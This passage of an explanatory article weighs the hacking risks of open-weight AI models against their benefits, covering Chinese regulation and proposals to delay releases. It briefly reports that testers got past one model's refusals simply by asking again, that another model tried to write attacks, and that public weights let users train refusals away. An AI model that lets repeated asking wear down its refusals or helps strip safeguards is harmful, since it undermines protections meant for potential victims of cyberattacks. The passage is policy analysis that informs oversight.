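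The 2026 tests found few safeguards against using the models for hacking. DeepSeek V4 Pro occasionally refused AISI's tasks, but the testers got round this by asking again. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from trying to write attacks. Training a model to refuse also does little good once its weights are public, because users can train the refusals away. An open-weight developer that takes the danger seriously therefore has to decide what to do about it before release.

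Chinese developers face a stronger authority at home than American developers do. Since 2023, generative AI services offered to the Chinese public have had to pass a security assessment and register with the internet regulator, though the regulator's main concern has been political content. In November 2026 the state planning agency promised faster AI legislation and safety standards for the whole life of a system, according to ifeng's *China fits AI with a 'safety valve'*. The same month Qiushi, the Communist Party's theory journal, published an essay warning that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. If Beijing comes to believe that, it could impose a slowdown on Chinese developers more easily than Washington could on American ones.

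### Two verdicts on open models

The spread of capability looks likely to defeat people who want the leading developers to hold back. A developer that has published its weights cannot watch for misuse, block a user or withdraw the model, as a closed developer can. Epoch AI reported in October that GLM-5.3 could turn security fixes for Firefox into working attacks, for about $1,000 each, before users had received the fixes. If OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to keep such an ability to themselves, they would delay its spread by about six months.

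Others think the same spread keeps a few companies from controlling the technology. A customer who can download a good model has an alternative if OpenAI doubles its prices. Outsiders can also study open models directly. AISI needs access to weights for some of its safety research, though weights do not reveal what data a developer used.

The two sides disagree most about security. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself against OpenAI's agents. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that a system that stops one attack can fend off millions more. According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, Henry Papadatos of the non-profit SaferAI calls this overstated, because a hospital cannot change its tactics in a week as a criminal gang can.

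Papadatos is right about organisations that are slow to update. A six-month lag gives defenders six months with the stronger closed models before attackers get something similar. A browser maker can do a lot in that time, but a hospital with ten-year-old equipment may do nothing. However, the argument applies to only a few abilities. Releasing the weights of a model that writes decent code or answers customers' questions for a thirtieth of the price does little harm, and it keeps the leading developers' prices down.

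Governments could therefore allow most open releases and ask developers to withhold or delay the few models that are unusually good at hacking or biology. Somebody would have to test each model before its weights were released, since nobody can do anything useful afterwards. The consent of Zhipu, Moonshot, DeepSeek and Alibaba matters most.
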